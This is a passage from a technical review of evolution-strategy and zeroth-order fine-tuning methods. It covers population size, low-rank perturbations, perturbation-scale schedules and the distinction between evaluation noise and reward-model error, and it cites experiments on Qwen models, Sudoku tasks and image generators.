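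When $K$ is well below $T/c$, the gain at the best learning rate is proportional to $K$. One update with 30 perturbations gains about as much as 30 updates with one perturbation each, and $K$ mainly determines how large the learning rate can be. This helps explain how MeZO can work with a single pair of evaluations per update while Qiu and colleagues use 30 perturbations.

Dailey and colleagues derive a matching result for z-scored updates. The expected movement along the gradient does not depend on $K$, and the loss from sideways movement is $\alpha^2T/2K$. At a fixed learning rate, the gain per update should therefore rise with $K$ and then level off. They tested this while tuning Qwen2.5 7B to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, without a learned reward model. At several points in the run, they drew 30 independent updates for each population size $K$ and measured how much each changed the score.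 The average gain levelled off at about $K=30$, although the updates kept shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$.

That plateau applies to their learning rate of 0.0005. According to the formula, a larger learning rate would need a larger population.

### Do a few directions carry the improvement?

The argument so far depends on $T/c$ being small in real models. As a reason it may be, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that a small number of strongly curved directions, which they call stiff, account for most of the improvement, and that this number does not grow in proportion to model size.

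If there are $k$ stiff directions, the part of a random perturbation that lies along them is a $k$-dimensional normal vector, whatever the number of weights $d$. If only this part decides whether a perturbation raises the score, the chance that a random perturbation helps depends on $k$ and not on $d$. Many perturbations will also have nearly the same part along the stiff directions and differ only in directions that do not affect whether the score rises.

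Their mathematical model is a quadratic with 128 directions, of which 16 are stiff, with curvature 1, and 112 have curvature 0.05. The total curvature $T$ is 21.6, and the curvature $c$ along a gradient in the stiff directions is 1, so $T/c$ is about 22. In simulated runs, the score improves quickly along the stiff directions while random drift slowly builds up along the others, which can make the score fall late in a run. Runs with larger populations drift less and end at a higher score.

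Liang and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on grade-school mathematics, science questions and a commonsense reasoning test, all scored by accuracy. For each model and task, they made 240 perturbed copies, scored them on a fixed set of prompts, and computed the average gain of the best of $N$ copies. The gain flattened beyond 30 to 40 copies, and larger models did not need more copies. With a small enough $\sigma$, the best of 30 improved on the original at every model size.

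This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it first appears, because the expected maximum of a sample flattens as the sample grows for almost any distribution, as Liang and colleagues note. For a normal distribution, it is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 draws, 2.0 with 30 and 2.2 with 50. The lack of any shift with model size is more informative, but even for a linear function, half of all perturbations point uphill in any number of dimensions. The result therefore suggests that the total curvature is modest, but does not show that a few directions account for most of it. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the best copy was chosen on the same prompts used to measure the gain.

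Liang and colleagues cite studies of other neural networks that found a few strongly curved directions and many nearly flat ones, but they did not directly measure the curvature of their own models. They also decline to claim that larger models are lower-dimensional, though Cognizant's company post about their paper, *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), says they are.

Other kinds of tuning provide indirect support. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reviews work in which fine-tuning succeeded within a small random subspace of the weights, and one study in which a model learned mathematical reasoning with only 13 parameters changed. These results show that a small subspace can contain a good solution, but not how the objective curves outside it.

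#### Progress without a single good perturbation

Liang and colleagues attribute the success of small populations to the chance of sampling a perturbation that helps. Experiments by Dailey and colleagues contradict this part of the explanation. With $\sigma=0.001$ and 30 perturbations, every perturbed model scored below the unperturbed one for much of the run, yet the model kept improving.

This is probably because the perturbations all have nearly the same length. If the curvature is spread over enough directions, it lowers all their scores by a similar amount, and the remaining differences still show which perturbations point more uphill. Dailey and colleagues also tried using only the best perturbation as the update, scaled down to the normal update length. The model improved, but by less than with the weighted average. The best of $N$ perturbations is therefore an imperfect guide to what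 the averaged update will do.

Their formulas also give a lower bound on the effective number of curved directions, $T^2/\operatorname{tr}(Q^2)$. If the average perturbed score lies $m$ standard deviations below the unperturbed score, this number must be at least $2m^2$, so a gap of three standard deviations implies at least 18. Nobody has established an upper bound for models of this size, so "a few" could still mean dozens or many thousands.

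*Hyper-ES* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same geometry. It argues that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable on large language models because random perturbations are nearly perpendicular to any useful direction. It instead searches a small space built from descent directions. The point about angles is correct, but it proves the conclusion only if movement perpendicular to the useful direction harms the model. Published successes with direct evolution strategies suggest that it often doesn't, at least over a few hundred updates.

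### What tests of population size found

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, compared populations of 8 and 16 on Sudoku puzzles that take at least 15 turns to solve. They used plain evolution strategies on two Qwen3.5 models, with task success as the reward. The table gives the share of test puzzles solved at the best point of each run and at its end.

| Model size | Population | Best | Final |
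|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 | 5.10% | 2.95% |
| 4 billion | 16 | 35.42% | 22.92% |
| 9 billion | 8 | 30.21% | 30.21% |
| 9 billion | 16 | 37.50% | 30.21% |

The untuned smaller model solved 10.42%, so tuning it with eight perturbations made it worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models need fewer perturbations because more of the nearby directions are useful. They rightly call the evidence preliminary, since it covers only two models and a test set of 32 puzzles. In their main comparison, the smaller model reached 42.71% with a population of 32, more than the larger one did with 8 or 16. The larger model's final score may therefore have stalled for reasons other than having enough perturbations.

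*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern on grade-school mathematics, again with correctness as the reward. The performance of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights declined late in training at populations of 8 and 16 but kept improving at 32 and 64. For the versions with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the curves for populations of 16, 32 and 64 stayed close together. Zheng and colleagues also improved a web-browsing agent with 27 billion weights using a population of only eight.

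Model size may be a proxy in these tests for how well the reward separates perturbed copies. Weak models solve few problems, so many of their perturbed copies tie or differ by a single answer. Cho and Han describe a threshold population below which almost no mirrored pair gives a usable signal, and they find that the threshold depends on how coarse the reward is. This is consistent with MeZO needing only one pair on a smooth training loss, while populations of about 30 are common with right-or-wrong rewards. A learned reward model gives finely graded scores, so it may need fewer perturbations than these tests suggest, unless its evaluation noise is large. No published test discussed here varied the population with a learned reward model.

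### What to perturb

The simplest choice is to perturb every weight, which takes no decision about which parts of the model matter.

Low-rank adapters reduce the number of dimensions to perturb. The developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ of size $m\times n$ and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, which together contain $r(m+n)$ numbers for an adapter of rank $r$. With $m=n=4096$ and $r=8$, the developer perturbs 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 256 times fewer. The cosine between the estimate and the gradient is therefore 16 times higher for the same population. But if most of the omitted directions were flat, meaning that the reward barely changed along them, perturbing them was hardly slowing training, and removing them will speed it up by much less than one would predict from the cosine. The adapter may also be unable to represent the change that the developer wants.

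Adapters need their own perturbation scale. Adding noise $E$ to $B$ and $F$ to $A$ changes the product by

$$(B+\sigma E)(A+\sigma F)-BA=\sigma(EA+BF)+\sigma^2EF$$

so the effect of a given $\sigma$ depends on how large $A$ and $B$ are at the time. On the other hand, very small adapters allow methods that would be impossible on a full model. Qiu and colleagues mention earlier work that tuned up to 1,600 adapter weights with algorithms including CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns a complete covariance matrix for its perturbations.

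#### Low-rank perturbations of the full weights

EGGROLL, which Sarkar and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, keeps all the weights trainable but makes each perturbation cheap. In its simplest form, the perturbation of a weight matrix is $ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are random vectors of length $m$ and $n$. For an input $z$, the perturbed layer computes

$$(W+\sigma ab^\top)z=Wz+\sigma\,a\,(b^\top z)$$

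The machine can multiply by $W$ for many perturbed models in one batch, then add a small correction for each. The update is a weighted sum of $K$ rank-one perturbations, so it can have rank up to $K$. Successive updates can add up to any change in the weights, while a fixed-rank adapter can only make changes up to its own rank.

For one layer and a small $\sigma$, restricting the perturbations in this way barely increases the error when the matrix is large. The expected squared error is $(m+2)(n+2)-1$ times $\|g\|^2$, compared with $mn+1$ times for ordinary normal perturbations, an increase of only 0.1% for a 4096×4096 matrix. The cosine for a given population therefore stays about the same, and the benefit of EGGROLL is speed, which lets a developer use a larger population.

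#### Input noise

An image generator's input noise might contain 16,384 numbers. Thirty perturbations then give a cosine of about 0.04, more than 600 times the value for 7 billion weights. Input noise is far easier to optimise in this respect, but the search has to start again for each picture, whereas tuned weights can be reused for every later prompt.

### Shaping the perturbations

When the coordinates of the perturbations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, changing the distribution cannot stop the error from growing with dimension. The minimum error that Ma and Huang proved for this case is only slightly below the error of normal perturbations.

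Ma and Huang's directionally aligned perturbations, whose inner product with the gradient has constant magnitude, remove the error along the gradient but leave the error perpendicular to it unchanged. The squared error in coordinate $k$ falls from $\|g\|^2+g_k^2$ to $\|g\|^2-g_k^2$, which is a large improvement only when a few coordinates contain much of the gradient. Using an estimate of the gradient to align the perturbations, Ma and Huang report faster convergence and higher final accuracy than existing zeroth-order methods when classifying film reviews with OPT-1.3B, a supervised task.

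*Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Seung, Lee and Ko, 2026) presents LOREN, which lets the variance of the perturbations differ between directions. It draws them from a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, so the expected estimate is $\Sigma g$ instead of the gradient $g$. If the variance is small in strongly curved directions, the update takes shorter steps there and longer ones in flatter directions, as second-order methods such as Newton's do.

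A full covariance matrix for billions of weights would not fit in any memory. LOREN therefore learns a single vector $a$ for each layer, with one entry per column of the weight matrix, and uses

$$\Sigma^{-1}=I_m\otimes(\rho I_n+aa^\top)$$

Here $\otimes$ repeats the bracketed $n\times n$ matrix for each of the layer's $m$ rows, and $\rho$ is a positive constant. The variance is $1/(\rho+\|a\|^2)$ along $a$ and $1/\rho$ in every direction orthogonal to $a$. The scores that update the weights also update $a$, so learning the shape takes no extra evaluations.

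Seung and colleagues tuned two small language models on four text-classification tasks with supervised losses, giving every method six evaluations per update. The table shows average accuracy for some of the methods. LOZO, another low-rank method, builds its gradient estimate from low-rank matrices without adapting to curvature.

| Method | DistilBERT (66 million weights) | RoBERTa-large (355 million) |
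|---|---|---|
| MeZO | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| LOZO | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| MeZO with Adam | 64.6% | 73.6% |
| LOREN | 65.4% | 70.1% |

LOREN's lead over MeZO is large, but curvature may not be the main reason. LOREN also uses a baseline and momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. MeZO with Adam does about as well as LOREN on the smaller model and better on the larger one. Dbouk and colleagues found almost no difference between Adam and plain steps after careful tuning, so MeZO may have done worse here because of its learning rate. LOREN does use up to 27.3% less peak memory than MeZO with Adam.

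LOREN is also in some tension with Liang and colleagues' hypothesis, because it perturbs least along the strongly curved directions, which they hypothesise carry most of the improvement. Shaping perturbations this way should help most when the remaining gains lie in flatter directions and the steep ones require a lower learning rate.

### Signs that the population is too small

A score that drops below its starting value, as the smaller Sudoku model's did, is the clearest warning that $K$ may be too small. The learning rate $\alpha$ may instead be too high, since the loss from sideways movement depends on $\alpha^2/K$. Halving $\alpha$ reduces that loss as much as quadrupling $K$, without requiring more perturbations per step. If the lower rate makes the run stable but too slow, more perturbations are worth the extra computation.

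Repeated updates from a saved checkpoint give a more direct test. The developer draws several independent updates with $K$ perturbations and several with $2K$, applies each to a fresh copy of the checkpoint, and compares the average gains on a large fixed set of prompts. A clearly higher gain with $2K$ means that the population is too small for the current learning rate. Forming the updates for 30 repeats at populations of 30 and 60 takes 2,700 evaluations, compared with 15,000 for a run of 500 updates at $K=30$. Fewer repeats may be enough if the difference is large.

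Frequent tied scores are another sign, especially with rule-based rewards. If most of the population gets the same score, only a few perturbations determine the update. Adding perturbations helps, and so does using more prompts per perturbation. Which is the better use of a fixed budget depends on the evaluation noise.

Two results that look like signs of failure can occur in a run that is working. Two independent updates to a model with 7 billion weights will be almost exactly perpendicular, with an expected cosine of about four billionths at $K=30$, even when both improve the model. All the perturbed scores can also fall below the unperturbed one.

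Scoring more perturbations makes the update follow the gradient of the reward model's score more closely, including any part of that gradient that comes from the model's errors, so it will not make the score agree better with users' opinions.

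## Setting the perturbation scale and changing it during a run

A larger population reduces the error from trying too few directions. Changing the perturbation scale $\sigma$ reduces one of two other errors and increases the other. If $\sigma$ is large, the estimate follows the gradient of a heavily smoothed version of the objective. If it is small, the perturbed versions score nearly the same, and evaluation noise hides the differences between them.

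### The bias from coarse perturbations

For a smooth objective, a Taylor expansion gives the size of the blurring. Averaging over $\varepsilon$ removes the gradient term, because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero, and leaves the curvature:

$$J_\sigma(\theta)=J(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)+O(\sigma^4)$$

The trace of $H$ is the sum of the curvatures over all $d$ coordinates. Zheng and colleagues prove this formula and the matching one for gradients:

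$$\nabla J_\sigma(\theta)=\nabla J(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla\operatorname{tr}(H)+O(\sigma^4)$$

A large trace does not by itself bias the gradient. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights and the objective's second derivative with respect to each weight averages $-0.0001$. With $\sigma=0.001$, blurring lowers the score by 0.35. If the trace is the same at neighbouring points, blurring lowers their scores equally and the gradient does not change. Blurring biases the gradient only where the trace varies, so it causes no bias at any $\sigma$ for a quadratic objective, whose trace is constant.

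Where the trace does change, the bias favours flatter regions. For example, a one-dimensional objective might have two separate Gaussian peaks, one with height 1 and width 0.1 and the other with height 0.8 and width 1. Blurring reduces a peak of height $A$ and width $w$ to $Aw/\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma=0.05$, the narrow peak has height 0.89 and the wide one 0.80. With $\sigma=0.1$, the narrow peak falls to 0.71, and the wide one, still 0.80, is now higher.

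Zheng and colleagues regard this preference as a form of regularisation. It helps if the narrow peak is an accident of the training prompts or an error in the reward model, but a run with coarse perturbations may also never converge to a narrow peak that is a real improvement.

### The best scale in one dimension

Take a function $f$ of a single number $x$, and a two-sided estimate that steps exactly $\sigma$ to each side:

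$$\frac{f(x+\sigma)-f(x-\sigma)}{2\sigma}=f'(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{6}f'''(x)+\dots$$

The second term is the bias. If each score also has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two scores has noise variance $2s^2$, and dividing by $2\sigma$ turns this into $s^2/2\sigma^2$. The expected squared error is therefore

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2f'''}{6}\right)^2+\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

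The derivative with respect to $\sigma$ is zero when $\sigma^3f'''^2/9=s^2/\sigma^3$, which gives

$$\sigma_{\text{best}}=\left(\frac{3s}{|f'''|}\right)^{1/3}$$

For $f(x)=x^3$, the third derivative is 6 everywhere, so the error formula is exact. With $s=0.1$, the best $\sigma$ is 0.37. The table lists the typical (root-mean-square) error in the slope at several scales, with one score per side and with the average of 100 per side.

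| σ | Bias | Error, 1 score per side | Error, 100 scores per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Averaging 100 scores reduces $s$ to 0.01 and moves the best $\sigma$ from 0.37 to 0.17. The error falls from 0.24 to 0.05. A developer who paid for the extra scores but left $\sigma$ at 0.37 would still have an error of 0.14, nearly all of it bias. Even with the best $\sigma$, the error falls only in proportion to $s^{2/3}$, so a hundred times as many scores make the estimate about 4.6 times as accurate. (Normally distributed perturbations sometimes reach well beyond $\sigma$, which triples the bias to $\sigma^2f'''/2$ but leaves the trade-off intact.)

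The noise term assumes that the two scores have independent noise. *Partially Informed Stochastic Optimization via Zeroth-Order Residual Tracking* (Chayti, Mirrokni and Jaggi, 2026) derives the same $1/\sigma^2$ penalty for problems in which each evaluation means deploying a decision and watching how people respond. It contrasts these with problems in which both evaluations can use the same random draws, so that most of the noise cancels in the difference and what remains no longer grows as $\sigma$ shrinks. Language models fall between these cases. Every perturbed version can answer the same prompts, but once two versions sample different tokens, their answers and scores diverge.

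### The best scale in many dimensions

For a population estimate without mirrored pairs, the scores vary across perturbations for three reasons: the slope, differences in curvature between directions, and evaluation noise. For a locally quadratic objective and normal perturbations, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\sigma^2\|g\|^2+\frac{\sigma^4}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H^2)+s^2$$

Only the slope term helps the update. If it makes up a fraction $q$ of the total variance, the expected squared error of the estimate is about $d\|g\|^2/(qK)$, so curvature and noise have the same effect as reducing the population from $K$ to $qK$.

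Suppose the gradient has length 20, the noise in each score is 0.01, and curvature is negligible. With $\sigma=0.001$, the slope produces a spread of 0.02 in the scores, so $q$ is 0.8 and 30 perturbations are as informative as 24 noise-free ones. With $\sigma=0.0001$, $q$ falls to 0.04 and 30 perturbations are as informative as about one.

The share $q$ is highest when

$$\sigma^4=\frac{2s^2}{\operatorname{tr}(H^2)}$$

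At this scale, curvature and noise contribute equally to the variance. Mirrored pairs cancel the curvature term, so they allow larger perturbations. In practice nobody knows $\operatorname{tr}(H^2)$ for a language model, but a developer can estimate $q$ directly from a few hundred scores using the procedure below.

### Why published scales differ a thousandfold

Dbouk and colleagues used $\sigma=10^{-6}$ for language models, and Ma and Huang used $10^{-5}$. Zheng and colleagues started near $10^{-3}$ in most of their experiments. Very small perturbations work well in the first two papers because the supervised losses are smooth functions of the weights, and scoring both sides of each difference on the same examples leaves almost no evaluation noise.

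When a model generates text by always picking its most probable next token, a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the whole answer and its reward unchanged. The objective is therefore flat over small regions of weight space and jumps where an answer changes. This is true even if the learned reward model is smooth, because it gives identical answers identical scores. Sampling the tokens at random makes the expected score smooth, but it adds evaluation noise. In both cases, the perturbations have to be large enough to change some answers, so moving from a supervised loss to a reward model is likely to require a much larger $\sigma$.

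Smoothing makes a stepped reward differentiable, but when $\sigma$ is small the gradient can still change sharply over short distances. For right-or-wrong rewards, Cho and Han show that the gradient of $J_\sigma$ changes by at most $2/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance. For $\sigma=0.001$ that is 2 million, so standard theory would recommend a learning rate below about $5\times10^{-7}$. Published runs use rates hundreds of times higher. Cho and Han attribute this gap to average curvature being lower than the worst case, since most directions in a large model are nearly flat.

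The number format sets a separate lower limit on the perturbation scale. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged.

### When the update leaves out the factor 1/σ

Before changing $\sigma$, a developer has to know how this will affect the step length, which depends on whether the update includes the factor $1/\sigma$. *EA4LLM* gives two versions of the update, one that multiplies the weighted average of perturbations by $\alpha$ and one that multiplies it by $\alpha/\sigma$. Cho and Han keep this factor, while Zheng and colleagues drop it and use $\alpha$ alone to set the scale. Kim and colleagues drop it for images and keep it for proteins.

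The next table shows how halving $\sigma$ with $\alpha$ fixed changes the step length. The change depends on whether the spread of the scores comes mostly from the slope or mostly from noise.

| Scores | Factor 1/σ | Spread mostly from slope | Spread mostly from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Kept | Same length | Twice as long |
| Raw | Dropped | Half as long | Same length |
| Z-scored | Kept | Twice as long | Twice as long |
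| Z-scored | Dropped | Same length | Same length |

Z-scores without $1/\sigma$ are common in language-model work, and they make a fading signal hard to notice. Dailey and colleagues show that for a linear, noise-free objective, the expected movement along the gradient is exactly $\alpha$ for any $\sigma$. With noise or curvature, it becomes $\alpha\sqrt q$, while the total step length stays at about $\alpha\sqrt{d/K}$. In the example above, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 would cut the movement along the gradient from 89% of $\alpha$ to 20% without changing the sideways movement.

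Steps can also become longer than the perturbations that produced them. The ratio of step length to perturbation length is $\alpha/(\sigma\sqrt K)$. For $\alpha=0.0005$ and $K=32$, it reaches 1 when $\sigma$ falls to about 0.00009. Below that, each update moves the model further than any of the scored perturbations did, so it relies on the slope staying the same beyond the tested range. Lowering $\alpha$ in proportion to $\sigma$ keeps the ratio constant.

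### Coarse early, fine late

Early in a run, the system may be on a flat stretch where fine perturbations all score the same, or near a minor peak with a better one further away. Coarse perturbations can reach beyond the flat stretch or the minor peak. Late in a run, smoothing bias can keep the system away from the true optimum. In one dimension, if the objective's second derivative at its peak is $-c$, the peak of $J_\sigma$ lies about $\sigma^2 f'''/(2c)$ away. The loss in score is proportional to the square of this distance, and therefore to $\sigma^4$, so halving $\sigma$ reduces the loss sixteenfold.

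A schedule that shrinks $\sigma$ near the optimum uses small perturbations when they need the most averaging, because the slope shrinks there too. Suppose $f(x)=-x^2/2$, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each score. At $x=0.5$ the slope has size 0.5, and with $\sigma=0.2$, averaging about 13 scores per side reduces the noise in the slope estimate to a fifth of the slope. At $x=0.05$ the slope is ten times smaller. The same relative accuracy then takes 1,250 scores per side with $\sigma=0.2$ and 125,000 with $\sigma=0.02$.

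On this quadratic, the extra scores for $\sigma=0.02$ would be wasted, because coarse perturbations cause no bias there. More generally, neither formula for the best $\sigma$ contains the slope, so getting closer to the optimum is no reason to reduce $\sigma$ if the noise and the shape of the objective stay the same. Reducing $\sigma$ makes sense when the developer also reduces the noise, either by scoring more prompts or by lowering the learning rate, which averages the noise over more updates.

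Dailey and colleagues compared runs on their Sudoku task with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.0001, 0.00025 and 0.001. The two smaller values produced more perturbed models that beat the original, but those runs made much less progress than the run with $\sigma=0.001$.

They also took checkpoints from Sudoku and arithmetic runs and scored 300 perturbation directions at nine scales. For the untuned model, the average score barely changed with $\sigma$, while the spread of scores grew roughly in proportion to $\sigma$. By the hundredth update, coarser perturbations clearly lowered the average, and by the five-hundredth they lowered it more. Directions that scored relatively well at coarse scales still tended to score relatively well at fine ones, but the correlation weakened as the scales moved apart. A coarse perturbation can therefore identify a good direction for a much smaller step, even late in a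 run.

Each run kept $\sigma$ fixed, so these results do not rule out reducing it late in a run. The smaller values of $\sigma$ might also have done better with a lower learning rate. But the results do show that a perturbed model's failure to beat the original is a poor reason to reduce $\sigma$.

### A test of decay schedules on Sudoku

Zheng and colleagues tested a schedule directly in *Agentic ESOpt*. Their perturbation scale follows half a cosine wave from a starting value $\sigma_0$ to a final value $\sigma_T$ over $T$ updates:

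$$\sigma_t=\sigma_T+(\sigma_0-\sigma_T)\,\frac{1+\cos(\pi t/T)}{2}$$

They tuned Qwen3.5-4B for 100 updates, with 32 perturbations each, on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 cells to fill one per step. The reward was again task success. The table gives the share of test puzzles solved at the end of training.

| Perturbation scale | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
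| Fixed | 85.4% | 55.2% | 42.7% |
| Cosine decay to a positive floor | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| Cosine decay to zero | 85.4% | 54.2% | 28.1% |

Decaying the perturbation scale to a positive floor beat keeping it fixed in all three settings, but the 15-step result is weak evidence for using smaller perturbations late in a run. In that setting, the fixed scale was 0.0005 and the schedule went from 0.0007 to 0.0005, so the decaying run never used smaller perturbations than the fixed one. Its ten-point lead can only come from starting with larger ones. In the two settings with shorter puzzles, the fixed scale was 0.001 and the schedule went from 0.001 to 0.00025. Those decaying runs ended with smaller perturbations than the fixed runs and led by four and seven points.

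Each length also had only 32 test puzzles, so one puzzle is worth about three points. The reported standard deviations, 2.6 to 5.9 points for the fixed and floored schedules, come from three evaluations of the trained models. They do not include variation between training runs with different random seeds, which could be larger than the gaps of four and seven points.

The drop to 28.1% with decay to zero is harder to attribute to chance. Zheng and colleagues call it overfitting, meaning that the model became too specialised to its 32 training puzzles. The fixed step length could also explain it. In a cosine decay to zero, $\sigma$ falls to 15% of its starting value three-quarters of the way through and to 2.4% nine-tenths of the way through. The perturbed models then play almost identically, and their scores differ mainly because the experiment sampled moves at random. Z-scoring rescales these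 random differences, so the model still takes full-length steps. If this run also started at 0.0007, its steps were longer than its perturbations for roughly the last quarter. Training scores would distinguish the two explanations, since overfitting would raise them and random drift would lower them.

Zheng and colleagues used various schedules elsewhere in the same paper. For mathematics and document questions, they lowered $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 0.0005. For the web-browsing agent with 27 billion weights, they kept it at 0.0015 throughout. When the aim was to find the best solution to one fixed problem, they let $\sigma$ fall to zero, reasoning that generalisation no longer mattered. They acknowledge that the best settings can depend on the model, the rewards and the task, and leave an automatic schedule to future work.

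### Adapting the scale to the measured gradient

A developer can also let recent estimates determine the scale. Clark, Moursounidis and colleagues (2025) do this in *BOND* for a network that contains a black-box component. They estimate the component's derivatives from two-sided differences, perturbing one input at a time, and use backpropagation for the rest of the network. At each update, they draw the perturbation size uniformly between a lower and an upper bound.

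The lower bound on the perturbation scale is a small constant representing baseline noise, divided by the smallest running average of the gradient across the inputs. It rises as the gradient shrinks, so that the difference in output stays above the noise. Each input has its own upper bound, which grows when recent gradient estimates for that input agree and shrinks when they cancel out. Both bounds are meant to get the sign of each derivative right, which Clark and colleagues consider more important than its exact size.

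Their method assumes that the component can be differentiated three times, and they tested it on frozen neural networks, where the only noise was rounding error. In those tests, the lower bound on the perturbation size was usually orders of magnitude below the upper bound. With a noisy reward model, the bounds could cross near an optimum, because the lower bound rises and the upper bound falls as the slope approaches zero. No perturbation size would then satisfy both bounds, and the developer would have to average more scores or stop. The method also needs two evaluations for every input, which rules it out for optimising all the weights of a language model. The idea of tying the lower bound to noise divided by slope is easier to reuse than the formulas.

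#### A measured curve of accuracy against scale

Researchers can rarely compare a zeroth-order estimate with the true gradient, but He, Lee and Ooguri (2026), in *Exploring the holographic entropy cone via reinforcement learning*, had a test case with a known answer. They study which combinations of entropies can occur in certain quantum systems. Their reward is the cosine similarity between a target list of entropies and the closest list a reinforcement-learning run finds. This reward is computed without a learned reward model, but it is noisy because a run may miss the best solution.

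He and colleagues perturbed the target in random directions, fitted a linear regression to the rewards, and compared the result with the exact gradient. The estimate was poor for perturbations smaller than 0.005, but near 0.02 its cosine with the exact gradient was above 0.99. Taking the best of ten runs at each perturbation size improved the estimate for small perturbations but made little difference from about 0.01 upwards. This matches the noise side of the trade-off, where either averaging or larger perturbations can reduce the noise. Accuracy did not decline at the largest sizes they tried, so their results do not show where smoothing bias would begin to matter. They tested a single point in a space of only seven dimensions, and 0.02 is specific to their problem.

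### A test with a learned reward model

Kim and colleagues tested different scales with a learned reward, using ZeNO, their method for optimising an image generator's input noise. ZeNO perturbs the current noise vector $z$ by mixing it with fresh normal noise:

$$z'=\sqrt{1-\beta}\,z+\sqrt{\beta}\,\varepsilon$$

The variance $\beta$ corresponds to $\sigma^2$, so $\beta=0.01$ means $\sigma=0.1$. Shrinking $z$ slightly keeps the overall variance at 1, the value the generator is designed for. The generator was SDXL-Turbo, which produces an image in one step, and the reward was an aesthetic score from a network trained to predict how attractive people find an image.

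| β | Equivalent σ | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 6.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 4.585 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 4.582 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 4.586 |

The smallest setting, $\beta=0.01$, was clearly the best. Kim and colleagues did not try smaller values, so the optimum could be lower still. The three larger settings have almost identical scores, which suggests that the search had stopped working altogether by $\beta=0.05$. A bias that grew with $\sigma$ would probably have made the scores decline gradually.

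The cause may be a second role that $\beta$ has in ZeNO, rather than the perturbations. After estimating a direction, the method also adds new random noise of scale $\sqrt\beta$ to the current vector. Without any reward, the vector would keep a correlation of about 0.37 with its starting value after 200 updates at $\beta=0.01$, but less than 0.01 at $\beta=0.05$. The coarser runs may have found good directions and then lost their progress to this noise. Testing this would require separate settings for the perturbations and the added noise.

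The paper also leaves unclear how the coarser settings compare with no optimisation. Its main results list 5.43 for SDXL-Turbo without optimisation, which would mean the coarser settings made the pictures worse. But the same results list 4.65 for choosing the best of many random noise vectors. Choosing the best by aesthetic score cannot lower the average score, so the two figures probably come from different conditions, or one is wrong.

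### Choosing a starting scale, a schedule and a floor

The following procedure estimates the useful share $q$ from scores alone. It assumes a population estimate without mirrored pairs.

1. Choose four candidate scales, each about three times the last. For the weights of a language model with a reward on generated text, 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003 cover the published range. For an image generator's input noise, try values on both sides of 0.1.
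2. Draw 30 perturbation directions and use the same ones at every scale. Score each direction and its mirror image on two separate batches of prompts, each as large as the batch planned for training. This takes 480 evaluations, as many as 16 updates with a population of 30.
3. For each direction and batch, halve the difference between the two mirrored scores. This removes the curvature term. The covariance of these half-differences between the two batches estimates $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$, because noise that differs between the batches averages out.
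4. Divide the covariance by the variance of the single scores across directions within a batch. The result estimates $q$. Start with the scale that has the highest value, and if several are close, take the coarser one, because the slope will shrink during the run. With 30 directions the estimate is rough, so ignore small differences.
5. If $q$ is close to zero at every scale, score more prompts per perturbation before starting. If the mirrored scores also fall far below the unperturbed score at every scale, try finer candidates.
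6. Keep $\sigma$ fixed at first and save checkpoints. Repeat the test when progress slows. Reduce $\sigma$ only if a finer scale now has a similar or higher $q$, or if a short trial from the checkpoint with a finer scale gains more on a large fixed set of prompts.
7. For a planned decay, use the cosine formula with a positive floor. The floors in *Agentic ESOpt* ranged from a quarter to about seven-tenths of the starting value, which is a reasonable range to try first. With z-scores and no factor $1/\sigma$, lower $\alpha$ in the same proportion as $\sigma$.
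8. Set the floor above three limits: the scale at which $q$ becomes too small for the planned population, the scale at which $\alpha/(\sigma\sqrt K)$ approaches 1, and the spacing of the number format. The limit from $q$ rises as the slope shrinks, so check it again late in the run. If it rises above the current $\sigma$, score more prompts or stop the run.

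## Separating noise in the scores from errors in the reward model

Scoring more prompts lets a developer use finer perturbations, because it reduces evaluation noise. It leaves reward-model error exactly as large as before.

### What averaging removes

Because evaluation noise averages to zero, the expected value of the population estimate contains only the slopes of the true objective and of the reward-model error:

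$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=\nabla J_{\text{true},\sigma}(\theta)+\nabla b_\sigma(\theta)$$

Here $b_\sigma$ is the reward-model error, smoothed in the same way as the objective. Using more prompts, sampled answers and perturbations brings the estimate closer to this sum but doesn't change the second gradient in it.

Suppose a perturbation makes answers ten words longer and slightly worse, so that the true objective falls by 0.01. If the reward model adds 0.3 points per hundred words, the extra length adds 0.03 and the expected score rises by 0.02. When the noise in the comparison with the original has a standard deviation of 0.1, the worse version scores higher 58% of the time. Using a hundred times as many prompts reduces the noise to 0.01 but leaves the reward model's error unchanged, so the worse version scores higher 98% of the time.

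### A comparison with 200 prompts per side

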